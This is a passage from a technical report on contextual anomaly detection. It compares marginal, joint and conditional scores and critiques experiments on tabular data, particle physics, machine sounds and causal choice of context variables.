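Another remedy is to keep a single threshold but set it for a lower overall error rate. Barber and colleagues prove that an overall rate of αδ guarantees a rate of at most α in any group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the data. They consider this unsatisfactory because it makes the prediction sets extremely wide. To guarantee a rate of at most 5 per cent in a context that makes up 10 per cent of the data, a heart monitor needs an overall rate of 0.5 per cent. This reduces the false alarm rate during exercise from 37 to 3.4 per cent, but it also widens the range of high resting heart rates that the detector accepts,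 from about 130–150 to about 115–165.

Equal false-alarm rates do not guarantee that a detector detects anomalies. Suppose rest and exercise were equally common and heart rate had a standard deviation of 8 in both. A pooled detector would then have the same false-alarm rate in both, and no context shift could change it. A resting heart rate of 140 would still receive the lowest possible anomaly score.

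Wilkinghoff and colleagues point out that the AUROC can also deteriorate when the mix of contexts changes, even though it needs no threshold. In the original example, suppose a fault makes the resting heart rate follow N(140, 12²), as if the person were exercising. The marginal score cannot distinguish these readings from normal exercise, but it ranks most of them above normal resting readings. With the same scores, the AUROC falls from 0.94 when exercise takes up 10 per cent of the time to 0.74 when it takes up half. Scoring by tail probabilities within each context gives an AUROC of almost exactly 1 for both mixes.

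### Adding the context to the observation

*Robust Contextual Outlier Detection* (2016) describes a conventional method that appends the context to the observation and treats all the variables alike. The resulting joint score penalizes observations in rare contexts. If one context is ten times rarer than another, an observation in it needs ten times the conditional density to avoid an alarm.

In the heart-rate example, the joint score catches both contextual anomalies in the table, a heart rate of 130 at rest and one of 70 during exercise. But its false-alarm rates are almost the same as the marginal score's, because rest and exercise readings overlap so little that the joint and marginal densities are nearly equal for normal readings. Like the marginal detector, a joint detector with an overall false-alarm rate of 5 per cent flags 37 per cent of normal exercise readings, and its overall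 rate rises to 19 per cent if the person exercises half the time.

*Unsupervised Contextual Anomaly Detection using Joint Deep Variational Generative Models* (2019) notes that the training data contain little information about normal behaviour in rare contexts, which is a reason for some caution there. Wilkinghoff and colleagues note that a context can itself be anomalous. Both concerns are easier to handle with two separate scores, −log p(x | c) for the observation and −log p(c) for the context. Their sum, −log p(x, c), can be the same for a strange reading in a common context and an ordinary reading in a rare one. A model of the joint density is still useful, because dividing that density by p(c) gives the conditional density.

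### Which anomalies each score is best at finding

Every score is the best one for some type of anomaly, because the Neyman–Pearson ratio of anomalous to normal density gives the greatest power. Zhao and Saligrama (2009) show in *Anomaly Detection with Score functions based on Nearest Neighbor Graphs* that when a test point comes from a mixture of the normal density f₀ and a known density f₁, thresholding f₁/f₀ is the most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate, whatever the mixture proportions.

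The same reasoning applies to records that contain both x and c. Let q(x, c) be the density of anomalous records, and let u(x) and v(c) be uniform densities over bounded ranges. The table shows the q for which each score is most powerful.

| Score | Density of anomalies, q(x, c) | What the anomalies look like |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, 1/p(x \| c) | u(x) p(c) | Any value of x, with contexts as common as in normal data |
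| Marginal, 1/p(x) | u(x) p(c \| x) | Any value of x, in a context where that value normally occurs |
| Joint, 1/p(x, c) | u(x) v(c) | Any value of x in any context, all equally likely |
| Ratio, p(x)/p(x \| c) | p(x) p(c) | Ordinary values of x, paired with contexts at random |

Dividing u(x) p(c | x) by the normal density p(x) p(c | x) leaves u(x)/p(x), which is the marginal score up to a constant.

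The marginal score is therefore the best choice when anomalies preserve the normal relation between x and c. In that case, practically every abnormal reading of 130 would occur during exercise. *Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) attributes the opposite assumption to the 2007 algorithm of Song, Wu and colleagues, which treats a record as anomalous if it violates the dependence of x on c. The last score in the table, the exponential of the negative pointwise mutual information, is best for mix-ups, such as a heart-rate trace attached to the wrong person's activity log.

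These results have two limits. First, they maximise power for a given overall false-alarm rate. Requiring the same rate within every context is stricter and can reduce overall power. Second, they assume that we know q. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020), a paper on searches for new particles, points out that no classifier is the most powerful against every possible anomaly. Its method compares the density of the collected data with the density expected from known physics. With unlimited data, this is the best way to reject the hypothesis that known physics explains everything, but it is probably not the best way to find any particular new particle.

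### When it is harmless to ignore context

Ignoring context is most clearly harmless when x has the same distribution in every context, because then p(x | c) = p(x) and c gives no information about x. Approximate independence is enough to limit the false-alarm rate in each context. If the pointwise mutual information never exceeds ε, then p(x | c) ≤ e^ε p(x) for every x. For any detector that ignores c, integrating over the values that raise an alarm gives r(c) ≤ e^ε R, where r(c) is the false-alarm rate in context c and R is the overall rate. With ε = 0.1 and R = 5 per cent, no context can have a rate above about 5.5 per cent.

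An analyst who knows the context can sometimes transform the data so that normal readings no longer depend on it. In the heart-rate example, converting each reading to a Z-score for the current activity gives the normal readings in both contexts an N(0,1) distribution. A single model of the adjusted readings then works for both, although the adjustment itself still uses the context.

Ignoring context can also be harmless if the anomalies lie outside the normal range of every context. If p(x | c) is below a small threshold in every context, then p(x) is below it too, because p(x) is an average of these densities. A heart rate of 250 has a marginal density of about 2 × 10⁻²¹. A threshold of 10⁻⁶ would catch it and flag fewer than one in 10,000 normal readings, whether the person was resting or exercising. Wilkinghoff and colleagues give violations of physical constraints as an example of anomalies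 that do not depend on context, and prefer marginal modelling for these because it is simpler.

In the third case, x reveals the context. A picture from a street camera shows whether it is day or night, so a separate record of the time of day may add nothing. Then p(c | x) = 1 for the true context, so the marginal density p(x) equals p(x | c) p(c) and ranks observations within each context in the same order as the conditional density p(x | c). A single threshold would still flag too many pictures from the rarer context, but a separate threshold for each context fixes this.

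The context must be identifiable from anomalous inputs as well as normal ones. A cut-off of 102 beats per minute would correctly classify 99.99 per cent of this person's normal readings as rest or exercise, but it would also classify a resting rate of 130 as exercise, so the detector would miss the anomaly. In the street scene, an image with an abandoned suitcase still shows whether it is day or night.

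### The argument for conditioning

Wilkinghoff and colleagues make the fullest argument for conditioning in their position paper. They treat abnormality as a relation between an observation and its context. In their example of a museum gallery at night, a staff member on patrol is normal, but an unknown person is an anomaly. A visitor may kneel during opening hours, but a staff member who does so is suspicious. Training on pooled data merges these contexts into one distribution, so the model cannot distinguish a change of context from a fault. They conclude that a detector should be given the context or infer it, and then judge the observation against p(x | c).

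They also give a reason against a common remedy for distribution shift, which is to learn features whose distribution is the same in every environment. Environments help define what is normal, so removing every trace of them may remove information the detector needs. This objection does not apply to the adjusted heart rates above, which are independent of activity for normal readings but still show when a resting rate is too high.

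The first of three objections that Wilkinghoff and colleagues answer is that a model that learns a shared representation of all the sensors already captures the context. They reply that such models usually learn to reconstruct or predict their inputs, which doesn't guarantee that the context stays separate from the behaviour being judged. This is a fair criticism of learned representations, but not of joint densities in general. An exact joint density determines every conditional density, and its only fault as a score is the extra factor p(c).

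The second objection is that a large enough generative model will learn the context by itself. The reply is that a larger model only estimates p(x) more accurately, and an accurate p(x) is still the wrong reference. The heart-rate example supports this reply because it used the exact marginal density. The reply is weaker if the input includes the context, as in a video with a visible clock. An accurate model of the whole input then determines how people normally behave at each hour, and the remaining task is to compute the right score from it.

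The third objection is that conditional models are complicated and need data from every context. The reply is that pooled models also need work that is easy to overlook, such as manual changes to thresholds and retraining after each shift, and that any detector needs exposure to varied contexts. This reply does not settle how finely to divide a limited data set. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how a conformal threshold varies with the number n of held-out records. If the records are independent and the scores have no ties, the false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about √(α(1−α)/(n+2)) around α. At α = 5 per cent, that is 0.7 percentage points with 999 records and 4.8 points with 19.

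For a context with only 19 records of its own, the pooled threshold may therefore work better, provided its false-alarm rate in that context is within a few percentage points of 5 per cent. For the person who exercises 10 per cent of the time, the pooled threshold's false-alarm rate during exercise is 32 percentage points too high, so a threshold set from even 19 exercise readings would usually be better.

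### Is detection without context ill-posed?

Wilkinghoff and colleagues go further and claim that anomaly detection "becomes ill-posed without a conditioning structure whenever normal behavior varies across regimes". Whether this is true depends on what the detector is meant to detect.

A model that ignores context fails when it must decide whether x is normal for context c but has no information about c beyond x. The density p(x) does not determine the conditional densities p(x | c). For example, a heart rate alone is not enough to determine whether the person is resting.

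Whether x is unusual overall has a definite answer. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* defines the normal region at level α as the smallest density level set with a probability of at least 1 − α. Once the analyst has fixed α and the coordinates, this set exists, and it is unique if the density has no flat parts. A model can also learn it without contexts. Zhao and Saligrama prove that, for smooth densities bounded away from zero, a score based on distances to nearest neighbours converges to the correct tail probability as the data grow.

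The marginal distribution is also stable under small context shifts. If the mix of contexts changes by δ in total variation distance, the distribution of x changes by at most δ, and so does the false-alarm rate of any fixed detector. Large shifts can cause large errors, as in the example where the false-alarm rate rose from 5 to 19 per cent. Those errors occur because the population changed, not because uniqueness or continuity failed.

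So the marginal problem is well-posed, but solving it does not solve the conditional problem. Similarly, Wilkinghoff and colleagues attribute the errors to miscalibration for individual contexts "rather than a failure of marginal modeling itself".

Li, Lu and colleagues (*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, 2025) draw the same distinction for detection without contexts. Their target is the probability that x came from a different distribution, which depends on the ratio p(x | OOD)/p(x), not on p(x) alone. In their example, normal data follow N(0,1) and anomalies follow N(2,1). A density model with the correct mean of 0 detects these anomalies less well than one whose mean is far too low, because the wrong model ranks every larger value as more anomalous. The correct model has an AUROC of 0.86, while the wrong model's AUROC approaches 0.92 as its mean falls.

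Sometimes the overall question is the one that matters. An engineer who wants to know whether a sensor ever leaves its rated range does not need to know what the machine was doing at the time. But whether a reading is rare overall depends on the mix of contexts, so anyone asking this must specify the population. For the person in the example, the marginal density at 130 beats per minute is 0.00235 if they exercise 10 per cent of the time and 0.0117 if they exercise half the time.

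## How much does context matter in experiments?

The calculations in the previous section used exact densities. A real detector has to estimate them, and a conditional model has less data for each context, so estimation errors could cancel its advantage. Experiments can measure the net effect, but the result depends heavily on the baseline, the anomalies and the scoring method. Where no source is named, the averages, standard errors and derivations below are original to this report.

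### Choosing a context automatically

In *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, King and colleagues compared two versions of a Wasserstein autoencoder, which compresses each record and flags those that it reconstructs badly. Training also pushes the compressed records towards a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The ordinary version reconstructs every feature. The conditional version treats one feature as context and gives it to the network both when compressing and when reconstructing, but scores each record only on the other features.

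To choose the context, King and colleagues train one model for each candidate feature, with a single pass through the training data. They then estimate the average of −log p(x | c) − log p(c) on held-out normal records, using the model's loss for the first term. They select the feature with the lowest average. The second term makes the candidates comparable, because each sum then covers the whole record. They can also choose to use no context. The procedure needs no labelled anomalies.

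The table gives the AUROC on each of the eight data sets. The last column uses whichever context gave the best result on the test data.

| Data set | No context | Chosen context | Best context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.654 | 0.687 | 0.695 |
| Security logs (beth) | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Census | 0.676 | 0.743 | 0.743 |
| Contraceptive choice | 0.702 | 0.751 | 0.787 |
| Network intrusion (kdd) | 0.674 | 0.639 | 0.872 |
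| Host and network logs (lanl) | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Solar flares | 0.678 | 0.895 | 0.906 |
| Spotify songs | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.711 |
| Average | 0.760 | 0.797 | 0.839 |

The chosen context improved the AUROC on four data sets, made no difference on two and reduced it on two. The solar flare data set accounts for nearly three quarters of the total gain, and the average gain on the other seven is only 0.012. The network intrusion result is uncertain because a second table in the paper gives 0.674 for the same method with no context selected.

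Some of the gains could be due to chance. The contraceptive data contain only 29 anomalies, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of at least 0.05, about the size of the gain. The difference between the models is somewhat more certain than this suggests, because both were tested on the same records. The solar flare data contain only 43 anomalies, but the gain there is too large to be this kind of noise. King and colleagues used one random seed and one split of each data set, so their results don't show how much the AUROC varies between training runs.

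They also report an average relative improvement of 11.69 per cent, and between 4.18 and 7.47 per cent for three other conditional models. These figures use the context that performed best on the test data, and finding it requires labelled anomalies. With the automatically chosen context, the autoencoder's improvement is about 5.5 per cent. Picking the best of many noisy results also exaggerates the benefit. If ten candidate contexts had no effect and their AUROCs varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best would still appear to improve AUROC by 0.046 on average.

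King and colleagues also divide each of the conditional autoencoder's scores by the highest training score in the same context, but they don't adjust the ordinary autoencoder's scores for context. Some of the gain may therefore come from this rescaling, which could be applied to the ordinary scores as well. The rescaling also tends to cause more false alarms in rare contexts, because the highest of a few scores tends to be lower than the highest of many, which makes the divisor smaller.

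The ordinary autoencoder receives the context feature and scores it along with the other features, so the comparison is between a conditional model and a joint one. King and colleagues' argument about variances, described in the previous section, is a reason to prefer p(x | c) to the marginal density p(x). It does not apply to this comparison, because an exact joint model already contains p(x | c), with its smaller variance.

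Their other argument does apply to joint models, which must also learn p(c). This is difficult and unnecessary when the context has thousands of values, such as user names. They cite a similar result from classification, where logistic regression, which models only a conditional distribution, usually overtakes naive Bayes, a joint model, once there is enough data. With very little data, naive Bayes can be better.

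King and colleagues define their anomalies by criteria such as customer behaviour, malicious events and demographic thresholds, none of which requires a mismatch between an observation and its context. Their results are therefore evidence that conditioning can help on ordinary benchmarks, but they provide little evidence of how well it finds contextual anomalies.

### Injecting contextual anomalies

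Bindini and colleagues created contextual anomalies in five public data sets of 308 to 4,177 records, in which the observation is a single number, such as the strength of a concrete mixture. They rescaled this number to between 0 and 1, picked between 2.4 and 9.7 per cent of the records at random, and moved the number up or down by 0.1 to 0.5 without changing the context variables.

Their detector is a version of the Z-score in which both the expected value and the standard deviation depend on the context:

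NS(x, c) = (x − f₁(c)) / exp(f₂(c)).

The functions f₁ and f₂ are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions that become more spread out where data are scarce. NS, the "normalcy score", is therefore a random variable. Its expected value is

(x − m₁(c)) exp(−m₂(c) + σ₂²(c)/2),

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of f₁ and f₂, and σ₂² is the variance of f₂. The detector uses the absolute value of this expectation as the anomaly score and reports a 95 per cent interval for NS alongside it. The last term means that the same deviation gets a higher score in a context with few data. If σ₂ is 1, the score is 1.65 times as high as it would be without that uncertainty.

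Bindini and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary Z-score based on linear regression, two earlier conditional detectors, and detectors that treat all variables alike. The conditional detectors are QCAD, which estimates the quantiles of x for each context, and ROCOD, which combines a regression with the average of records in similar contexts. The detectors that treat all variables alike include the local outlier factor, which compares the density around a record with that around its neighbours. The table gives the average AUROC over five rounds of injection.

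| Detector | Abalone | Concrete | Electric motor | Fish toxicity | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalcy score | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary Z-score | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| QCAD | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| ROCOD | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Isolation forest (joint) | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Local outlier factor (joint) | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

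The ordinary Z-score has an average AUROC of 0.91, against 0.74 for the isolation forest. The normalcy score raises the average to 0.95, mostly because of the yacht data. A linear prediction of x from c therefore gives most of the benefit. Bindini and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks overlooked this baseline.

Their claim that the non-contextual methods underperform on every data set is too strong. The local outlier factor, which ignores context, beats QCAD on the abalone data and ROCOD on the motor data, so a bad conditional model can be worse than a good joint one.

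The injection favours conditional detectors because the altered records have the same mix of contexts as the normal ones, and 1/p(x | c) is the most powerful score for almost exactly this type of anomaly. The experiment shows that conditional detectors find such anomalies when they exist, but it can't show how common they are in practice. Some of the altered records may not be anomalous, since moving a value by 0.1 can easily leave it within the normal range in a context where the normal standard deviation is 0.1.

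Bindini and colleagues tested whether the intervals identify unreliable scores by discarding the 5 per cent of records with the widest intervals. The AUROC rose from 0.97 to 1.00 on the yacht data and from 0.89 to 0.92 on the concrete data. Discarding the records with the most unusual contexts instead gave 0.97 and 0.86. However, the width of an interval also depends on x, because any uncertainty in f₂ is multiplied by the distance between x and its expected value. The widest intervals can therefore belong to anomalies as well as to rare contexts, and part of the change in AUROC may come from removing those anomalies from the test.

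Their medical experiment has a more serious problem, because its labels ignore context. They trained the detectors on 1,110 people with normal aortas and tested them on 351 patients with a heart-valve defect that often accompanies a widened aorta. The normalcy score had a significantly higher AUROC than QCAD and ROCOD. But each patient's label came from a medical guideline that calls any aorta above 40 mm dilated, whatever the patient's age, sex or size. A detector that ranked patients by diameter alone would have an AUROC of exactly 1. With these labels, a conditional detector's AUROC falls when it correctly accepts a large aorta in a large patient.

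### Looking for new particles at a given mass

Particle physicists can measure their context precisely. In *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation*, Nachman and Shih simulated collisions that produce two jets (narrow sprays of particles). The context m is the combined mass of the two jets. The observation x consists of the lighter jet's mass, the difference between the jet masses, and a measure of each jet's shape. An unknown particle with a mass of 3.5 TeV would produce extra collisions with m close to that value.

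The ANODE method estimates p(x | m) twice for a window in m from 3.3 to 3.7 TeV. One estimate uses the collisions inside the window, and the other interpolates from those outside it to give the density expected if there is no new particle. The score is the first estimate divided by the second, so it is high for types of collision that are more common than expected.

Nachman and Shih compared ANODE with CWoLa ("classification without labels"), which trains a classifier to distinguish collisions inside the window from those just outside it. The classifier takes x as input, but not m. If x is independent of m in ordinary collisions, the new particle is the only difference it can learn.

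The test data had about 60,000 ordinary collisions in the window and 400 that involved the new particle. An excess of 400 is about 1.6 times the random variation in the total, far below the factor of 5 that physicists require for a discovery. Selecting collisions with a high ANODE score multiplied this ratio by up to seven. CWoLa did slightly better than ANODE at thresholds that kept most of the new particles and much better at stricter ones. The four features were almost independent of m, so conditioning on m brought little benefit and added estimation error.

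Nachman and Shih then made the features depend on the context by adding 0.1m to both jet masses. This leaves the difference between the masses unchanged, so only one of the four features shifted, by about 30 GeV between the centre of the window and the centre of the neighbouring region on either side. CWoLa could still classify collisions by region, but it was no longer better than random guessing at finding the new particle. ANODE still improved the ratio by a factor of nearly 4.

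With exact densities, the change would not have affected ANODE, because for a fixed m it only changes the coordinates, and a ratio of densities does not depend on them. The fall from 7 to 4 therefore comes from estimation error, and Nachman and Shih attribute it to the harder interpolation.

They also used the estimated p(x | m) to predict the false-alarm rate in the window, which few anomaly-detection studies attempt for a specific context. The predictions were within about 25 per cent of the true rate for rates down to one in a thousand, and adding 0.1m to the jet masses barely affected their accuracy.

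*Anomaly Detection in Presence of Irrelevant Features* (2023) also states that CWoLa's performance drops drastically when the features depend on mass, but it partly cites the ANODE paper for this, so it is not an independent replication. It also states that ANODE is no longer the state of the art.

The experiment used only one hypothetical particle and one artificial dependence, and it doesn't show how a pooled density p(x) would perform. CWoLa failed because it used the context to label its training data, and so flagged an ordinary effect of the context as the new particle. Subtracting 0.1m from the jet masses would have restored its earlier performance, although with real data researchers would first have to estimate the dependence.

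### Machines under changed conditions

DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events) is a research challenge with a yearly task on recognising faulty machines by their sound. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025) describes data that come mostly from one context. For each machine, entrants receive 990 normal recordings from the original conditions and ten from changed conditions, such as a different speed, load or background noise. The test recordings come from both but are not labelled by condition, and the detector must use a single threshold for all of them.

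The organisers supply an autoencoder as a baseline. They calculate one AUROC for each set of conditions, comparing the normal recordings from those conditions with all the faulty recordings. These are the baseline's results for 2025.

| Machine | Original conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Toy car | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Toy train | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Bearing | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Fan | 0.71 | 0.39 |
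| Gearbox | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Slide rail | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Valve | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The fan's AUROC of 0.39 means a normal recording from the changed conditions usually scores higher than a faulty one. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. The averages are again 0.67 and 0.53, and the largest gap is for a toy car, with 0.76 and 0.38.

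Since both AUROCs use the same faulty recordings, the overall AUROC is their average, weighted by the share of normal recordings from each set of conditions. For the fan, it is 0.71 if 1 per cent of the normal recordings come from the changed conditions, as in training. It falls to 0.55 if half do, and to 0.42 if 90 per cent do. Someone who tested the detector on the training mix would not notice the problem.

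A second version of the baseline measures each reconstruction error in two ways, one suited to each set of conditions, and keeps the smaller result. This is the lowest-score strategy described earlier, so it can also hide anomalies. In 2026 it raised the AUROC under changed conditions from 0.38 to 0.53 for the toy car but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.57 for the valve. The average under changed conditions rose slightly in 2026 and fell slightly in 2025.

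These results don't show how much of the gap is due to ignoring context. Only 1 per cent of the training data comes from the changed conditions, so even a conditional detector would have little data about them to learn from. To separate the two causes, the organisers could give some detectors the conditions as an input, and train others on equal amounts of data from both sets of conditions.

In the final results of DCASE's 2026 challenge, the winning system scored 70.2 and the autoencoder 59.8. The official score combines the AUROCs for both sets of conditions with an AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates of up to 10 per cent, so an improvement in the total could come from any of these parts. The score also ignores each team's threshold. The systems ranked 29th and 32nd caught every fault with 50 per cent precision on all five machines, which is the result of raising an alarm on every recording.

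### Designing a fair evaluation

An experiment that measures the effect of context should use the same type of model and the same training data for the marginal, joint and conditional detectors. If the conditional scores are rescaled within each context, the marginal and joint scores should be too. Anyone choosing between several contexts must do so before seeing the test anomalies. An ordinary Z-score is easy to add, and the results of Bindini and colleagues suggest it will often be hard to beat.

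The test also needs anomalies that would be normal in another context. One way to make them is to take 100 normal heart rates from rest and 100 from exercise, copy all 200, and swap the activity labels on the copies. The normal and anomalous groups then contain the same heart rates, so every detector that ignores context has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A higher value shows that a detector uses the context. Some swapped readings may be plausible under their new label, so even a perfect model may not reach 1. Detectors that ignore context are guaranteed to fail this test, so it should accompany a test on real faults, with labels that take the context into account.

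Experiments should report the false-alarm rate for each context, at a threshold chosen without the test data. This requires more normal records than most benchmarks provide. If the true rate is 5 per cent, an estimate from 50 normal records has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, and reducing this to one point requires 475 normal records in that context.

The AUROC can be broken down in the same way. Let A(c, c′) be the probability that an anomaly in context c′ scores higher than a normal observation in context c, with ties counting half. If p′(c) is the share of normal observations in context c, and q′(c′) is the share of anomalies in context c′, then

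AUROC = Σ Σ p′(c) q′(c′) A(c, c′),

where the sums run over both contexts. When c and c′ are the same, A measures how well the detector ranks observations within a context. The other values show whether its scores are comparable between contexts.

In the earlier example of a fault that makes the heart beat at rest as it would during exercise, the marginal score has A(rest, rest) = 0.99 and A(exercise, rest) = 0.5. These two values explain why the AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.74 when exercise becomes more common. If papers published such values, readers could calculate the AUROC for their own mix of contexts.

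This kind of reweighting can simulate a context shift, but only among contexts in the test data. It cannot show the effect of a behaviour shift or a new context. Testing those cases requires new recordings, labelled by someone who knows the machine or the patient.

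## Which variables should count as context?

Conditioning on a variable can reveal an anomaly or hide it, depending on whether the fault also changes that variable. A small Gaussian model shows this. The model and its calculations are original to this report.

### Two faults in one machine

Suppose that two bearings in a machine share a coolant. Let F be the temperature of the coolant, X that of the first bearing and C that of the second, each in degrees above or below its average:

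X = F + e₁, C = F + e₂.

The terms F, e₁ and e₂ are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 9, 1 and 1. An engineer wants to monitor the first bearing and considers using the second bearing's temperature as context.

Without context, X has a variance of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.16. Given C, the expected value of X is 0.9C, because the covariance of X and C is 9 and the variance of C is 10. The remaining variance is 10 − 9²/10 = 1.9, which gives a standard deviation of 1.38.

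A coolant failure that raises F by 10 degrees heats both bearings. Without context, X is 10/3.16 = 3.2 standard deviations above its mean. But the expected value of X given C also rises by 9 degrees, so only 1 degree, or 0.7 standard deviations, remains unexplained. Context makes wear in the first bearing easier to detect. If wear raises e₁ by 5 degrees, X deviates by 1.6 standard deviations without context and by 3.6 with it, because C, and therefore the expected value of X, stays the same.

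At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, conditioning on C reduces the power to detect the coolant failure from 72 to 3 per cent but raises the power to detect wear from 16 to 85 per cent.

This can also happen when the fault moves the two variables by different amounts. If it moves X by a and C by b, it stands out by |a − 0.9b|/1.38 standard deviations after conditioning, which is less than without context whenever b is between about 0.63 and 1.6 times a. A fault in C alone can make a healthy X look anomalous. If the second bearing's sensor reads 5 degrees too high, a healthy first bearing appears 3.3 standard deviations too cold.

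### A causal rule

Now suppose the weather contributes 8 of the 9 units of variance in the coolant's temperature. Neither fault changes the weather. Given the outside temperature, X has a variance of 2. The table shows by how many standard deviations each fault stands out.

| Fault | No context | Second bearing as context | Outside temperature as context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coolant failure | 3.2 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
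| Wear in the first bearing | 1.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |

This suggests a rule: condition on causes of normal variation that the anomaly does not affect, and be wary of variables that it does affect. The reason is visible in the likelihood ratio. If q is the density of anomalous records and p that of normal ones, then

q(x, c)/p(x, c) = [q(x | c)/p(x | c)] × [q(c)/p(c)].

A conditional detector can use only the first factor. If the anomaly leaves the context alone and is equally common in every context, the second factor is 1 and the detector loses nothing. On average, x given c then provides at least as much evidence as x alone, because adding a variable to a record cannot reduce the evidence in it. In the coolant failure, by contrast, 95 per cent of the evidence is in C. (Evidence here means the average logarithm of the ratio.)

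A variable can serve as context without being a cause. Data from a nearby weather station would also work, since the fault does not affect it. If bearings fail more often in hot weather, q(c) differs from p(c), but conditioning on c discards only the base rate of faults and keeps the evidence from the reading.

An affected variable can still be useful if something else monitors it. Suppose the engineer can measure F. The coolant failure then stands out only in F, by 3.3 standard deviations, and wear stands out only in X given F, by 5, so the engineer can tell where the fault began. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) describes this use of causal models. One anomaly in a complex system typically sets off many others, and modelling each variable given its direct causes helps to find the mechanism that failed.

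If only X and C are available, the engineer can run both detectors, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent. The combined false-alarm rate is at most 1 per cent, and the power is at least 64 per cent against the coolant failure and 79 per cent against wear.

### What normal data cannot settle

Training data with only normal records cannot show what a fault would change. The joint distribution of X and C would be the same in a machine where heat flowed from the first bearing to the second, with C = 0.9X plus noise of variance 1.9. In that machine, wear that raised X by 5 degrees would also raise C by 4.5, so the wear would stand out by 0.7 standard deviations after conditioning on C, instead of 3.6.

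Choosing the context that predicts X most accurately is also unreliable. The second bearing leaves a variance of 1.9 in X and the outside temperature leaves 2.0, so an engineer who wanted the best single predictor would choose the second bearing, which hides coolant failures. King and colleagues' automatic selection has the same limitation because it also uses only normal records.

Some researchers estimate the causes from the data. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies a causal discovery algorithm to past sensor readings, and one part of its model then predicts each sensor only from that sensor's estimated causes. This addresses the first half of the rule, but a cause can still be faulty, and a prediction based on it will then make its effects look normal.

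Another test, used in *Learning a Normal World Model for Few-Shot Boundary-Calibrated Abnormality Detection* (2026), keeps a window of normal sensor readings fixed and replaces its operating context. A context from the same operating regime barely changed the anomaly score on average. On two of the data sets, a context from a different regime raised it enormously. This is good evidence that the model uses the context, but the second bearing would pass the same test, because replacing C with a reading from an unrelated time would raise the average squared score from 1 to 9.5.

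Data from separate contexts may also fail to show whether the context changes a mechanism or only the range of its inputs. Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, imagine a quantity that responds to temperature only above freezing. If every winter record is below freezing, the quantity looks independent of temperature in winter. The season may have changed the mechanism, or it may only have kept the temperature in a range where it has no effect. If winter and summer temperatures overlapped, we could test whether the mechanism had changed. Without that overlap, any detector used on the first warm day of January has to rely on an untested assumption about whether summer records at that temperature are a valid reference.

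Finally, the choice of context depends on which anomalies matter. *Wisdom of the Contexts* argues that no single context is right for a whole system, because a context that reveals one anomaly may be irrelevant to another. Without labelled anomalies, an analyst cannot check the choice. The paper proposes combining several contexts and asking an expert to label a few records, which show how useful each context is.

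### Context and nuisance

A context variable changes what is normal, whereas a nuisance variable changes the observation but should not change whether it is judged an anomaly. For example, staining is a nuisance variable in tissue samples because hospitals stain them differently, but a tumour is an anomaly whatever its colour.

Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, give a simple example with three variables. Normal points satisfy x₁ = x₂, and x₃ records the environment. A detector that uses only x₁ and x₂ works in every environment, but one that uses only x₁ cannot tell the normal point (1, 1, 1) from the anomaly (1, 2, 1). If normal points instead satisfied x₁ = x₂ in one environment and x₁ = x₂ + 1 in another, x₃ would count as context, and no rule based on x₁ and x₂ alone would be right in both.

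The same variable can be both a nuisance and context. In a museum, the hour is a nuisance because it affects the brightness of a camera image, and context because it affects who may be in the room. Carvalho and colleagues warn that a bank fraud detector could rely on the hour because most normal transactions occur during business hours. It might then miss fraud at noon and flag ordinary payments by people who are active at night. They treat the hour as incidental, but a bank that knew each customer's habits could reasonably use it as context.

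### Backgrounds as a nuisance

Most experiments on nuisance variables use images. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li (2022) trained classifiers to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. They varied the share of birds that appeared on their usual background, water or land. At 50 per cent, the background gives no information about the type of bird. They then tested an OOD detector based on the classifiers' outputs, using empty scenes of water and land as well as unrelated images such as house numbers.

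The table shows the percentage of these images that the detector missed at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The last column is the average over three test sets.

| Birds on their usual background | Empty water and land scenes | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 19 |
| 70% | 74 | 37 |
| 90% | 74 | 51 |

The classifier labelled 94 per cent of the empty water scenes as waterbirds, which supports the explanation that it relied on the background. But the detector missed 60 per cent of the empty scenes even without correlation in the training data, so correlation cannot be the whole cause. The rise from 60 to 74 per cent is also uncertain, because it is only about 1.6 standard errors with four training runs per setting.

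Ming and colleagues also prove that stability across environments does not show that a classifier ignores the background. In their model, the background features have a different average in each environment. If there are at least as many background features as environments, and these averages are linearly independent, then the best classifier gives some combination of these features the same weight in every environment. A classifier can use this combination and still pass a test for invariance. An image with no relevant object can then receive any level of confidence, depending on its background. Images have many background features and data sets usually have few environments, so the condition is easy to meet.

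### Removing a known nuisance

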